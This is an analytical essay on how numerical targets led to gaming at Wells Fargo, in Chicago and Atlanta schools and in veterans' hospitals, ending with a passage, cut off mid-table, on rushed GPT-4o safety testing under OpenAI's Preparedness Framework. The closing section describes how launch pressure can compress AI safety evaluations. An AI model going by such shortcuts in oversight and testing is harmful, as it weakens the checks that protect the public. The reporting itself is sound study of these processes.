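Wells Fargo's own rules forbade most of what its bankers did to fake sales. The bank trained staff in those rules, ran a hotline for reporting breaches and dismissed about 5,300 people for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016. The misconduct continued because the bank punished the people it caught but kept its sales goals, and because its checks were much weaker than its executives believed.

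### The rules and the people who enforced them

Wells Fargo had a code of ethics and a statement of principles called Vision & Values. Staff called sales cheating "gaming", which internal investigators defined as manipulating or misrepresenting sales to earn pay or meet goals. When gaming cases increased in 2002, the Community Bank set up a task force on sales integrity. According to the bank's independent directors, it introduced training and a certification that covered everyday sales situations, the code of ethics, the consequences of gaming and ways to report it. It also changed some incentive plans and began to track how many new accounts customers funded.

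Employees could report breaches at any hour through a hotline and website called EthicsLine. A corporate investigations group outside the Community Bank handled the serious allegations, and the directors found no sign that business managers could overrule its conclusions.

Federal law requires national banks to insure themselves against dishonest employees, and Wells Fargo's policy did not cover anyone known to have committed certain dishonest acts, so the bank generally had to dismiss them. In 2002, investigators found that almost everyone at a Colorado branch had gamed a sales promotion, partly by issuing debit cards without customers' consent. Tellers said their managers had told them to take part or had supported it. Several people lost their jobs or resigned, but dismissing everyone else involved would have removed most of the branch's tellers and bankers. The bank asked its insurer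 for an exception and got one.

### Twelve years of warnings

In their August 2004 memo, the investigators projected that gaming cases would rise from 63 in 2000 to 680, and dismissals from 21 to 223. They recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating sales goals and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them. The chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several Community Bank managers received the memo, but Carrie Tolstedt, then head of regional banking, apparently did not. A task force wrote to her about its work that December but left out the memo's contents.

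In 2011, the Community Bank's human resources department started another project on sales integrity. The project team reported in 2012 that some managers rated staff on sales alone, which made people afraid of losing their jobs. The project leader advised Tolstedt's team to stop raising the goals, drop the referral goals for tellers and consider changing the incentive plan. The division lowered its overall goals slightly for 2013 but kept the referral goals. The project mainly led to more training and monitoring.

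Regional leaders also objected. At a meeting with Tolstedt in August 2012, one West Coast participant proposed that the bank stop counting second checking accounts towards sales goals, because bankers were selling them to people who had no use for them. In 2015 a regional leader was still arguing for the change, and wrote, "one day we will be asked why it was part of the goal process". Tolstedt did not agree to test the change until 2016.

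Matthew Raphaelson, who set the goals with Tolstedt, knew about the risk. In October 2012 he told the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, that he kept in mind investor Charlie Munger's remark that low goals reduce performance and high goals "increase the percentage of cheating". Raphaelson called goal-setting a balancing act, but the bank had no reasonable estimate of how much cheating there was, so he could not weigh it against output.

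The *Los Angeles Times* made the problem public in October 2013. That December, in a passage quoted by Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, it reported that employees had forged signatures and ordered credit cards without permission to meet quotas. The bank reduced its goals for 2014, but the independent directors judged the lower goals still unachievable.

The board's information lagged well behind the investigators' figures:

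| Date | What directors learned | What internal records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Sales misconduct appeared among other kinds of fraud in audit committee papers | 935 dismissals and resignations in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012 |
| February 2014 | Sales practices were a "High" risk and likely to get worse | 1,229 in 2013 |
| February 2015 | The risk had fallen to "Medium" | 1,293 in 2014 |
| May 2015 | One investigation had led to 230 dismissals | No change to the totals for 2013 and 2014 |
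| May 2016 | 1,327 employees had gone in 2014 and 960 in 2015 | The ethics office supplied these figures |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 had gone since 2011 | – |

The board's risk committee had asked for the total number of dismissals before its May 2015 meeting. A draft presentation said that about 1% of regional bank employees had been dismissed for sales violations in 2013 and 2014, but someone removed the figure during a conference call. Nobody the directors' lawyers interviewed could remember why. The directors concluded from emails that the division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, had probably argued, with Tolstedt's support, that the figure was unreliable.

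The audit committee had accurate figures for two of the five years by May 2016, four months before the directors say they learned the total. But emails from the time support the directors' claim that executives withheld the number in 2015.

### Reading 1% as good news

In November 2013, after the first newspaper article, chief executive John Stumpf asked how many people the bank was dismissing for sales violations. The answer was about 1% of the Community Bank's workforce a year, or roughly 1,000 people. Stumpf and Tolstedt took this as evidence that the other 99% were behaving properly. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low and thought it showed the bank's employees were more ethical than the general population, though he admitted he had no data to support this.

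The 1% annual dismissal rate counted only people the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in five, 5% of staff would have been breaking the rules each year. A 1% annual chance of dismissal also adds up to almost 5% over five years, and the bank kept giving the same sales goals to the people it hired as replacements.

Stumpf was still using the figure in May 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney had sued the bank. He wrote to a colleague that about 1% of staff lost their jobs for gaming the system and that the problem was "not systemic". But a steady rate of dismissals suggests a systemic cause. A few dishonest recruits might explain one bad year or branch, but they don't easily explain why the bank had to dismiss another thousand people every year.

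Those dismissed were also almost all junior staff. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine people above the level of branch manager were dismissed or resigned after a sales investigation. In 2011, the bank dismissed 13 bankers and tellers at a California branch for manipulating referral credits. The dismissed employees wrote to Stumpf that their managers had condoned the practice and that it was happening across the division. The bank responded by forming another task force.

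### How the bank screened complaints

The most detailed evidence on EthicsLine comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) ruled against Russ Anderson after a 38-day hearing. She appealed, and a settlement in October 2025 set the decision aside without an admission by her or a judgment on the merits. The decision's conclusions therefore have no legal force, but the bank records and testimony it cites are still useful evidence.

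About half of all EthicsLine complaints concerned sales. Most went to a monitoring team that Russ Anderson oversaw within the Community Bank, and few got any further. In 2014 the team considered about 11,000 allegations from all sources that were not serious enough to go straight to the corporate investigators. It forwarded 693 of them, about 6%, almost the same proportion as in 2013.

The team's rules explain much of this. If someone alleged that a banker had opened a checking or savings account without permission, the team looked at how many of that banker's new accounts lacked a customer signature:

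| Accounts without a signature | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Under 15%, and no customer complaints | Closed the case |
| 15% to 40% | Closed the case and suggested training to the banker's managers |
| Over 40%, or more than 100 accounts | Spoke to up to five randomly chosen customers |

The team generally needed three of those five customers to confirm the problem before it referred the case, although one falsified record was enough. If a banker had opened 30% of the relevant accounts without permission, the chance that at least three of five random customers would be victims is only about 16%. Even if half of the accounts were unauthorised, the banker would escape referral half the time. The team also had to reach the customers, who had to remember what they had agreed to, and some bankers had changed their customers' phone numbers. A banker who forged signatures would have had few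 missing signatures, so the first test was weakest against some of the worst offenders.

The team's automatic monitoring was even narrower. From July 2014 it flagged only employees above the 99.99th percentile for suspicious deposits, about four people a month. In April 2015 the team lowered the threshold to the 99.95th percentile, which flagged about 18 a month. A percentile threshold flags the same share of staff however common the misconduct is, so the team would have received no more names if every banker had doubled their number of faked deposits.

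The OCC estimated that this monitoring, including an earlier version in 2013, identified about 700 employees and 24,500 suspect accounts. PwC found about a million such accounts from January 2013 to September 2016. Both numbers are rough, because PwC's total includes accounts it couldn't rule out and the OCC's seems to count only one month of activity for each employee. But even ten times the OCC's number would be less than a quarter of PwC's.

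### What happened to people who complained

Some former employees said the bank had punished them for refusing to cheat or for reporting those who did. The House Republicans describe wrongful dismissal lawsuits, beginning around 2011, by staff who had missed their sales targets and said the bank fired them for refusing to open fraudulent accounts. These are only allegations, and an employee dismissed for low sales has an obvious reason to make them. But many could be true, since a banker who refused to fake sales would tend to have lower sales than colleagues who faked them.

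The independent directors reported no pattern of retaliation, but their review was limited and unfinished. Their lawyers chose ten files from 2011 to 2013 from a list of 115 possible whistleblower cases and found no documents suggesting deliberate retaliation. They tried to interview 11 former employees, and three agreed. The bank's employment lawyers examined the files of 885 people, most of whom may simply have called EthicsLine under their own names and faced disciplinary action within a year. They marked eight files as raising "concerns", which the directors' lawyers were still checking when the report came out.

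Files are unlikely to reveal retaliation because a manager who wants to punish a complainant will usually record another reason, such as lateness or poor sales. A better test would compare the discipline rates of callers who gave their names and similar colleagues who had not called. The directors reported no such comparison, so their review doesn't support the claims of retaliation but gives little reason to dismiss them.

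Retaliation aside, staff had reason to doubt that a complaint would achieve anything. In December 2013, a human resources manager wrote that employees' misconduct was in many cases "either encouraged or studiously ignored by their store management". When the monitoring team closed a case by suggesting training, it sent the suggestion to the managers.

### A quality rule that led to faked deposits

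Wells Fargo tried to discourage useless accounts by giving sales credit only for accounts that held money. The minimum was $100, according to one investigation record. If a customer didn't want a new account, a banker could still meet the rule by moving $100 into it from the customer's existing account, often moving the money back later. The bank called this simulated funding. Some bankers used their own money instead.

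The rule probably reduced the number of empty accounts, but bankers who were still willing to cheat now moved customers' money without authorisation instead of leaving the accounts unused.

Managers could exploit the rule without faking anything. The Community Bank set minimum funding rates for its managers, and Pam Conboy, who ran Arizona, told a district manager to keep branches' rates above 87.5%. She warned against aiming for 100% because of the "opportunity costs", meaning the sales that branches would miss by being too careful. She was treating the permitted 12.5% of unfunded accounts as room for more sales. She did not tell bankers to lie in this instruction, but a branch under pressure to sell had reason to open as many unfunded accounts as the minimum allowed.

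Employees defeated another quality check, the bank's customer surveys, by entering false phone numbers for unhappy customers. This damaged one of the bank's few independent sources of information about its sales. Stumpf wrote in his May 2015 email that about two-thirds of the dismissals were for gaming the monitoring in ways like this, yet he apparently found that reassuring.

Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model helps explain why these safeguards failed. The bank wanted useful accounts and satisfied customers but could count only deposits and survey scores, so it rewarded those. Checks that the banker couldn't influence would have worked better. For example, a call to a customer on a phone number that didn't come from the banker would have been much harder to fake than a deposit.

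### Deference to the business

Wells Fargo told its divisions to "run it like you own it", and the Community Bank had its own risk and human resources staff. Russ Anderson reported directly to Tolstedt, whose goals she was supposed to challenge. Loughlin, the company's chief risk officer, could advise the division but could not order it to change its goals. When Tolstedt learned in September 2012 that Lisa Stevens, the West Coast head, had discussed the goals with Loughlin, she told Stevens to stop. Loughlin told Stevens the instruction was ridiculous, and he also attended a meeting of her regional presidents that month.

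Staff outside the division had different reasons for not pressing harder:

- **Lawyers** looked at the cost of lawsuits from dismissed employees, which was small. All the sales cases over one 18-month period had settled for less than $1 million.
- **Auditors** rated the controls "Effective" in December 2013, partly because the bank was finding offenders and dismissing them. In 2012 they had also judged the incentive plans to be adequately balanced, mostly from the plan documents and without interviewing bankers.
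- **Senior executives** believed well into 2015 that customers had not been harmed, because they counted only fees and other financial losses.

In January 2025 the OCC concluded that two senior auditors had failed to plan work that would detect the misconduct and failed to report it adequately to their superiors. Settlements that April ended the auditors' appeals.

The independent directors emphasised this decentralised structure, which clearly slowed the flow of bad news, but it can't be the whole explanation. Stumpf had authority over Tolstedt and had received complaints about sales pressure for years. He believed in the sales model, and one of Tolstedt's senior colleagues recalled that in 2012 most people thought he would refuse to abolish the goals. Even if risk staff had reported to headquarters, they would ultimately have reported to him. Loughlin also became more optimistic without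 any order from Tolstedt. By December 2014 he was calling the division's progress a "good story", and two months later he advised against cutting anyone's pay over it.

### Whether other banks were different

Russ Anderson disputes that Wells Fargo was unusual. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she says that every bank is a sales organisation, that some staff will always misbehave and that Wells Fargo was sometimes better than others at finding them. She points out that 5,300 dismissals over five years across 6,000 branches is less than one per branch per year.

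The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only the employees the bank caught, which is the mistake executives made with the 1% figure. American Banker notes that executives had taken steps that reduced the number of employees flagged for misconduct, so better monitoring would probably have led to more dismissals. A bank with few dismissals may have honest staff or may hardly be looking for misconduct, so dismissals are a bad way to compare banks.

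Her broader point has some support. Regulators had been scrutinizing British banks' sales practices, and Tolstedt visited London in 2013 to learn from those banks. The two similar banks in the 2004 memo had reduced dismissals over sales incentives, so they must have been dismissing people for this too. Staff turnover, a rough sign of pressure, was only moderately higher at Wells Fargo. Raphaelson presented 2010 figures that put its annual teller turnover at 33%, compared with 28% at other financial companies.

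The 2004 comparison also counts against Russ Anderson, because those two banks changed their incentives while Wells Fargo kept its goals for another 12 years. The House Republicans call Wells Fargo an outlier among large banks because of its management. They say its competitors centralised their control of risk after the 2008 financial crisis and Wells Fargo did not. They were also arguing against Democrats who wanted to break up the bank for being too big to manage, so they had a reason to present the failures as peculiar to one company. Other banks plausibly had some of the same misconduct, but to show that they had as much, Russ Anderson would need figures for the accounts they opened without consent, and she gives none.

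Her claim that the OCC paid little attention before the Los Angeles lawsuit is better supported. House Republicans, who were keen to blame Obama-era regulators, agree that the OCC had information about sales complaints and dismissals years earlier and took no meaningful action.

### What the code did achieve

The code and the insurance rules gave Wells Fargo clear grounds to dismiss people who forged signatures or invented sales, and most of those it dismissed admitted what they had done. But according to the 2004 memo, the bank was losing unemployment insurance cases brought by such employees, and judges had made disparaging comments about its sales incentives.

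The rules may also have deterred some staff from misconduct. One district manager told a new employee to do whatever it took to meet the numbers "unless it was downright unethical", which implies a limit. Nobody can say how many bankers stayed within that limit because of the code, since Wells Fargo had no comparable branches without one.

The complaints system also gave the bank much of the information it needed to find the cause of the misconduct, but management used this information mainly to find more people to dismiss. Investigators knew by 2004 that staff blamed the sales goals, and in 2013 the monitoring team's data led to the discovery of simulated funding in Los Angeles.

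After the scandal, Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals and began to email customers automatically when someone opened an account in their name. The customer knows whether the account is genuine, so this check doesn't rely on employees being willing to report a colleague. But it works only if the bank has the customer's real email address, and some bankers had replaced customers' addresses with their own.

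## Numerical targets in schools and veterans' hospitals

Some teachers in Chicago and some appointment clerks in American veterans' hospitals falsified records when their organisations set numerical targets, even though they sold nothing and earned no commission. The Chicago evidence is stronger than any from Wells Fargo because the stakes in Chicago rose while the method of detecting misconduct stayed the same.

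### How economists detected altered answers in Chicago

Every May, Chicago's public schools gave pupils a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt analysed third- to seventh-grade pupils' answers to each question between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classes in which a teacher or administrator had probably changed or supplied answers.

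One sign of this is a jump in scores followed by a fall. Real learning should mostly last, while a false gain disappears once the pupils move on to an honest teacher. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same grade, subject and year. They then combined that rank with the rank of the same pupils' gain a year later:

*score = (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²*

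A class whose gains rank at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. If an excellent teacher's pupils rank at 0.95 and then at an ordinary 0.50, their class scores 1.15. A class with ordinary gains in both years scores 0.50.

The other sign is a suspicious pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions on many answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and other test scores to estimate how likely the pupil was to give each answer, then searched each class for the least likely block of identical answers. Fifteen pupils in a weak class all getting the last five questions right is much more suspicious than ten bright pupils all getting the first five right, because the early questions are usually easy. They also checked whether answers were unusually similar across the class, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions,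 and whether pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Some honest classes will show both signs by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many would and counted only the excess. Suppose that, out of 1,000 classes, 14 of the 50 with the most suspicious answers also have extreme jumps and falls in their scores. If the pattern among less suspicious classes predicts only three, then 11 of the 14 probably cheated, or 1.1% of all classes. The actual estimates ranged from 1.1% to 2.1% for a single test, depending on the cut-offs. For cheating on at least one of the four tests pupils took each year, they ranged from 3.4% to 5.6%, which Jacob and Levitt summarise as at least 4 to 5% of classrooms a year.

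The true figure is probably higher. When the researchers changed three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class on real answer sheets, their method detected the change only 4% of the time. When they changed six answers for half the class, it still detected fewer than 60% of cases. False positives were rare, however. The method flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who had also raised half the class's scores by six questions, and it found no cheating when the researchers randomly sorted pupils into imaginary classes.

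### What happened when the stakes rose

Before 1996, teachers and parents used the test mainly to see how a child was doing. The new head of Chicago's schools, Paul Vallas, then attached consequences to it. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff if it did not improve. Pupils in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year. Teachers received no bonus under either policy.

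Cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or high-achieving ones. For a class one standard deviation below average, probation raised the estimated cheating rate per test by about 0.65 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.43, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. (These figures come from the study's results table; the two are swapped in its text.) A weak class subject to both policies would so have had roughly twice the usual rate. In the simplest analysis, the average effect across all classes was not statistically significant, as one might expect if most classes were in no danger of missing the thresholds.

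Jacob and Levitt checked every year's answers in the same way, so their estimates, unlike the allegations at Wells Fargo, didn't depend on anyone reporting a problem. Stronger classes also provide a rough comparison group, since they took the same tests under the same management. Other changes after 1996 could have affected weak schools in particular, but to explain the results, they would have had to produce both suspicious answers and temporary gains.

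An earlier version of the study found that teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles of national ability. A few extra correct answers could lift many of these pupils over the national norm and so help keep the school off probation. This resembles the near-miss effect in the 2004 word-puzzle experiment, but here teachers also had a practical reason to focus on near misses. Some may have cheated partly out of sympathy for a child who would otherwise repeat a year, though the data can't separate that motive from fear for the school.

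### The 2002 retest

In 2002, the school district let Jacob and Levitt test their method, as they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). They selected classes soon after the spring test, and a few weeks later specially trained staff retested 117 of them, keeping the answer sheets closely guarded. Jacob and Levitt suspected cheating in 76 of these classes, four of them because of anonymous tips. Another 17 had large gains but normal-looking answers, and they chose the other 24 at random. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale they used.

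| Type of class | Reading gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress on the retest, while classes with large gains and normal answers lost nothing. Lower effort on a retest that did not count would not explain this difference, because it would have lowered scores in every group. The mathematics results were similar but less clear-cut. The most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points but still had above-average gains, so some of them had probably also learned a good deal.

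The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 classrooms cheated on this test each year, but they knew of only one earlier case in a decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for it. Chicago's teachers therefore had much less reason to expect punishment than employees at Wells Fargo, which was dismissing roughly a thousand people a year for sales misconduct.

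### Atlanta's targets and test rules

In Atlanta, state investigators were able to ask who had changed answer sheets and why, which can't be determined from the sheets alone. Beverly Hall became superintendent of the city's schools in 1999 and set every school targets that grew steadily harder to reach, according to an *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* article quoted in *Former Atlanta School Head One of 35 Indicted in Cheating Scandal* (Bohon, 2013). Education Week (2011) reported that teachers said they had been threatened with penalties if they missed certain targets. Staff at successful schools received praise and sometimes bonuses.

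The written rules were hard to misunderstand. Georgia law required schools to give the state test under tightly controlled conditions, and each school had a coordinator responsible for this. Teachers were trained in the procedures and were not allowed to depart from them. Those who read questions aloud to the youngest pupils had to read each one exactly twice, without changing their voice in a way that might suggest the answer.

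*Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (Governor's Special Investigators, 2011) found cheating on the 2009 test in 44 of the 56 schools examined. It identified 178 educators as involved, including 38 principals, and 82 people confessed. At one school, teachers took answer sheets to a colleague's home for a weekend "changing party".

The investigators began by looking at erasures on tests. A company scanned the answer sheets of every elementary and middle school in Georgia and counted how often someone had erased a wrong answer and marked the right one. A school stood out if more than a fifth of its classes had counts over three standard deviations from the state average. In Atlanta, 52 of 90 schools (58%) met that threshold, compared with 54 of about 1,800 (3%) in the rest of the state.

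All these schools took the same test under the same state rules and federal law, so those can't explain why Atlanta was so much worse. The investigators blamed several factors but "primarily" the pressure to meet targets, according to the Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011). That is plausible, but teachers who confessed had an obvious reason to blame their superiors. Fear of retaliation also made cheating easier to sustain in Atlanta. The first person to report cheating to the investigators had already told the district, which quickly cleared the people he accused and reprimanded him. One teacher told investigators that she had cheated because she feared retaliation if she refused, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) reported. The investigation can't show how much cheating the same targets would have produced in a district that protected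 people who reported cheating or refused to take part.

After the state produced its erasure analysis in February 2010, that year's test had fewer suspicious erasures. The investigators took the drop as confirmation that people had cheated in 2009. The drop also suggests that a credible check can quickly reduce cheating.

A grand jury indicted Hall and 34 others in 2013. Hall died before she could stand trial. Many of the others made plea deals, and in April 2015 a jury convicted 11 of the 12 remaining defendants on charges that included racketeering, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Atlanta Public Schools Cheating Scandal*. Judge Jerry Baxter later defended his stiff sentences, saying in Education Week's *A Cheating Scandal Rocked Atlanta* (2017) that the cheating had "robbed a lot of kids of resources". Children with inflated scores had missed remedial teaching.

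### The 14-day appointment target

The Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and clinics for American veterans. By 2012 it had a national standard of seeing patients within 14 days. For existing patients, the software counted the wait from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. For new patients, it counted from the day a clerk created the appointment or put the patient on the electronic waiting list.

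Both starting points were easy to falsify. Suppose a veteran asks on 1 March to be seen as soon as possible, and the first free appointment is on 20 April. The true wait is 50 days. If the clerk finds the free slot, leaves the program and starts again with 20 April as the desired date, the recorded wait is zero. For a new patient, the clerk can instead keep the request on paper until 10 April and then create the appointment, which makes the recorded wait 10 days.

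Headquarters knew about these tricks years before the scandal. In April 2010, the senior official William Schoenhard sent regional directors a memo with a long list of forbidden practices, which some staff called "gaming strategies". Many were ways to meet an earlier 30-day standard. Besides using false desired dates and unofficial lists, clerks could make an appointment without telling the patient, who would probably miss it, and then restart the count of days waited. For most practices the memo explained how to catch offenders, for example by comparing the dates in the doctor's notes and the scheduling software. It also said that such practices "will not be tolerated" and that staff might already have invented new ones.

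A directive that June repeated the main rules and required the head of each facility to certify compliance every year. In May 2013, headquarters waived the requirement for that year. Directors had resisted signing because they feared that the department's inspector general might later find their statements inaccurate. They completed a checklist instead. Phoenix reported that it was identifying and avoiding improper scheduling, as did 114 of the 127 other facilities that responded. In the laboratory, managers who certified a code behaved better than those who only read it, but these directors apparently objected to certifying because somebody might check what they had signed.

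### Phoenix and the national audit

Whistleblowers' allegations about the Phoenix hospital reached the national press in 2014. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) is the fullest account. The hospital's director, Sharon Helman, had launched a "Wildly Important Goal" to improve access to primary care, with posters showing each clinic's progress. In her self-assessment for 2013 she described a "tremendous improvement", and her rating brought her a 1.5% raise and an $8,495 award, but the department later rescinded both. Doctors' performance pay also depended partly on how soon they had appointments available.

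The inspector general's staff checked two of her claims against random samples of appointments:

| Measure | Helman's claim | Inspector general's estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care patients seen within 7 days of the desired date, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% | 49.5–68% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% | 8–24% |

Even the lower estimates make performance look better than it was, because they leave out veterans who were still waiting. About 1,400 people were on the official waiting list in April 2014, and investigators found more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it. Of 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors asked how they set the desired date, only 10 said they used the date the patient wanted. Eleven staff said they "fixed" long waits afterwards, or had been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a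 later desired date. Another 28 had printed requests or received printouts of them, which some kept in their desks for weeks.

Some of these clerks may have broken the rule without knowing it or meaning to deceive anyone. Ten of the 30 who used the wrong date said someone had taught them to do it that way, and only about 53% of primary care schedulers had completed the required training. Their managers had less excuse, since regional reviewers had told Phoenix in January 2012 and May 2013 that it was not following the scheduling policy. In July 2013, an analyst at the hospital also objected that it was unethical to celebrate the goal while veterans waited weeks for staff to create their appointments. Participants in an ethics meeting recommended telling all staff how many people were on the waiting list, but the hospital did not publish the number at that time.

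The inspector general's doctors reviewed 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays linked to scheduling or access, six of whom had died. The doctors could not establish that the delays had caused the deaths.

The department's own audit, in May and June 2014, covered 731 facilities. Of the scheduling staff interviewed, 13% said they had been told to enter a desired date other than the one the patient had requested, and at 76% of facilities at least one person said so. Nobody independently verified the results, and the auditors thought the complicated rules had confused many clerks. But they concluded that facilities did not have enough appointments to meet the 14-day target, and that imposing it without first working out the resources needed was a failure of leadership.

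The department's ethics centre warned in 2007 that leaders who set unattainable goals "invite employees to game the system". The acting secretary removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts only after the VA Office of Inspector General published an interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths*, in May 2014.

### Schools and hospitals compared

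| | Schools in Chicago and Atlanta | Veterans' hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| What the target measured | Pupils' scores on a yearly test | Days waited for an appointment |
| Who produced the figures | School staff, who collected the answer sheets before scoring | Clerks, who typed in the dates |
| What a miss could cost | In Chicago, probation and possible closure of the school; in Atlanta, penalties for staff | Ratings and pay for managers and doctors; pressure from supervisors for clerks |
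| What the written rule said | Keep the tests secure and do not help pupils with answers | Record the date the patient wants and use only the official waiting list |

In both schools and veterans' hospitals, the people under pressure also handled the records used to judge them. Chicago's teachers legitimately erased stray marks and darkened faint answers on the answer sheets before sending them off. The people harmed could seldom see the falsification. A veteran knew how long he had waited but not what wait the software had recorded, and a child had no way of knowing that someone had corrected her answers. They were therefore less able to complain than a bank customer who receives an unwanted debit card.

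Somebody's pay or job could depend on each of these targets, but the person who falsified the record was not always the one with money at stake. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* describes the veterans' scandal as leaders creating a fake waiting list. The inspector general's evidence suggests a less centralized practice, in which clerks changed dates one at a time because supervisors wanted long waits to disappear from a report. At one clinic, schedulers did it to keep their names off a supervisor's list. Removing the director's award might have reduced that pressure, but only if her superiors had also stopped judging her by the number.

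### Whether the targets also brought real gains

Several studies that Jacob and Levitt cite suggest that holding schools accountable for test scores can raise achievement. NCTQ, an American organisation that studies teacher quality, argued that the cheating Jacob and Levitt found was too rare to rule out such tests, particularly since statistical checks can detect it.

The Chicago evidence gives this view some support. If 5% of classes cheated and each inflated its reading scores by 16 points, the district average would rise by only 0.8 points, compared with a normal yearly gain of about 14. Cheating on the scale Jacob and Levitt detected therefore can't explain a large improvement across a district. Classes with large gains and normal answer patterns also kept those gains when retested under strict conditions. But the retest doesn't show that targets caused the gains, because excellent teachers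 could have produced them without targets. Other studies found that much of the rise in scores under high-stakes testing did not carry over to different tests of the same skills, which suggests that some of it came from preparing pupils for one exam.

The goal seems to have brought one real improvement at Phoenix. The hospital measured access partly by the wait for the third-next free appointment, since a first or second opening may be only a cancellation. For new patients, this wait fell from 231 days to about 129 between October and November 2012, when staff cancelled appointments more than 90 days away and gave those patients earlier ones. It fell again, from 111 days to about 18, between February and May 2013, as the hospital moved new patients to the waiting list and clerks held back requests. The inspector general estimated that 13% of new patients were seen within 14 days in the 2013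 financial year and 16% in August 2013, a difference well within the margin of error.

Jacob and Levitt thought schools could greatly reduce answer tampering at fairly low cost by adopting the kind of security used in college entrance exams. That would protect the scores without giving up the targets, but it would not stop lawful gaming. Other researchers they cite found schools suspending disruptive pupils during test periods and serving more calories on test days. Better security would have helped the veterans' hospitals less, because accurate records would not have created more appointments. But with accurate records, headquarters would have known by 2010 that its facilities needed more doctors or a longer waiting-time target.

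## Launch dates and safety testing at OpenAI

A launch date is also a performance target, and a company can meet it by giving its safety checks less time. People who tested AI models for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, complained in 2024 and 2025 that tests were rushed. In 2026 it emerged that executives had cited a release date when they rejected a warning about security. Unlike the cases in Atlanta and Phoenix, the complaints do not involve invented results. Most come from people who would not give their names, and OpenAI disputes much of what they say.

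### What the safety framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in force in spring 2024, covered catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Staff had to rate each model low, medium, high or critical for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous action, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.

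The framework called for tests as often as necessary to catch any real change in a model's abilities, including before, during and after training. A preparedness team ran the tests and reported to a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leaders. The group made recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designated made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. Leaders could also decide without the group.

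The framework set no minimum time for the tests or for the group's review. It did address commercial pressure, calling for regular safety drills that would consider how to withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture".

### One week in May 2024

GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework. The Washington Post reported in summer 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests. The testers compressed the tests into a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

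OpenAI did not deny that the safety tests were done in a week, so the dispute is over whether a week was enough. A member of the preparedness team, whom the company put forward as a representative, said it was long enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

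The team had prepared for the short schedule. The representative said that he spoke in April to company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and that they agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. The team also did dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

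The fallback was a sensible precaution because it allowed staff to report a serious problem without asking their leaders to miss the date. It also makes the party weaker evidence than it looks, since OpenAI could have held it for the earlier version. But the plan dealt only with alarming results, so it would not have helped much with unfinished tests or unclear results, which a short schedule is more likely to produce.

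In a second, harsher account, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported that the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. According to one source, they pleaded with Murati for more time and she said the date could not move. The sources said OpenAI had chosen 13 May to take attention away from Google, which was due to present its AI products at a conference on 14 May. They also said the tests were not entirely complete or verified at launch, although the preliminary finding was that the model was safe.

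OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The launch came a day before Google's event, but the timing alone can't establish the motive. The sources differ between a week and nine days, perhaps because they counted from different points. The preparedness representative and the anonymous source contradict each other on the more important question of whether the team finished the tests.

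OpenAI also tested the model outside the final week before launch. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the published safety report on the model, describes evaluations throughout training and "a final sweep before model launch". More than 100 outside testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour between early March and late June. That work began about two months before the launch and continued after it. Much of it concerned speech, which OpenAI left out of the first release.

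### Whether OpenAI broke its own rules

| What the framework required | What happened with GPT-4o |
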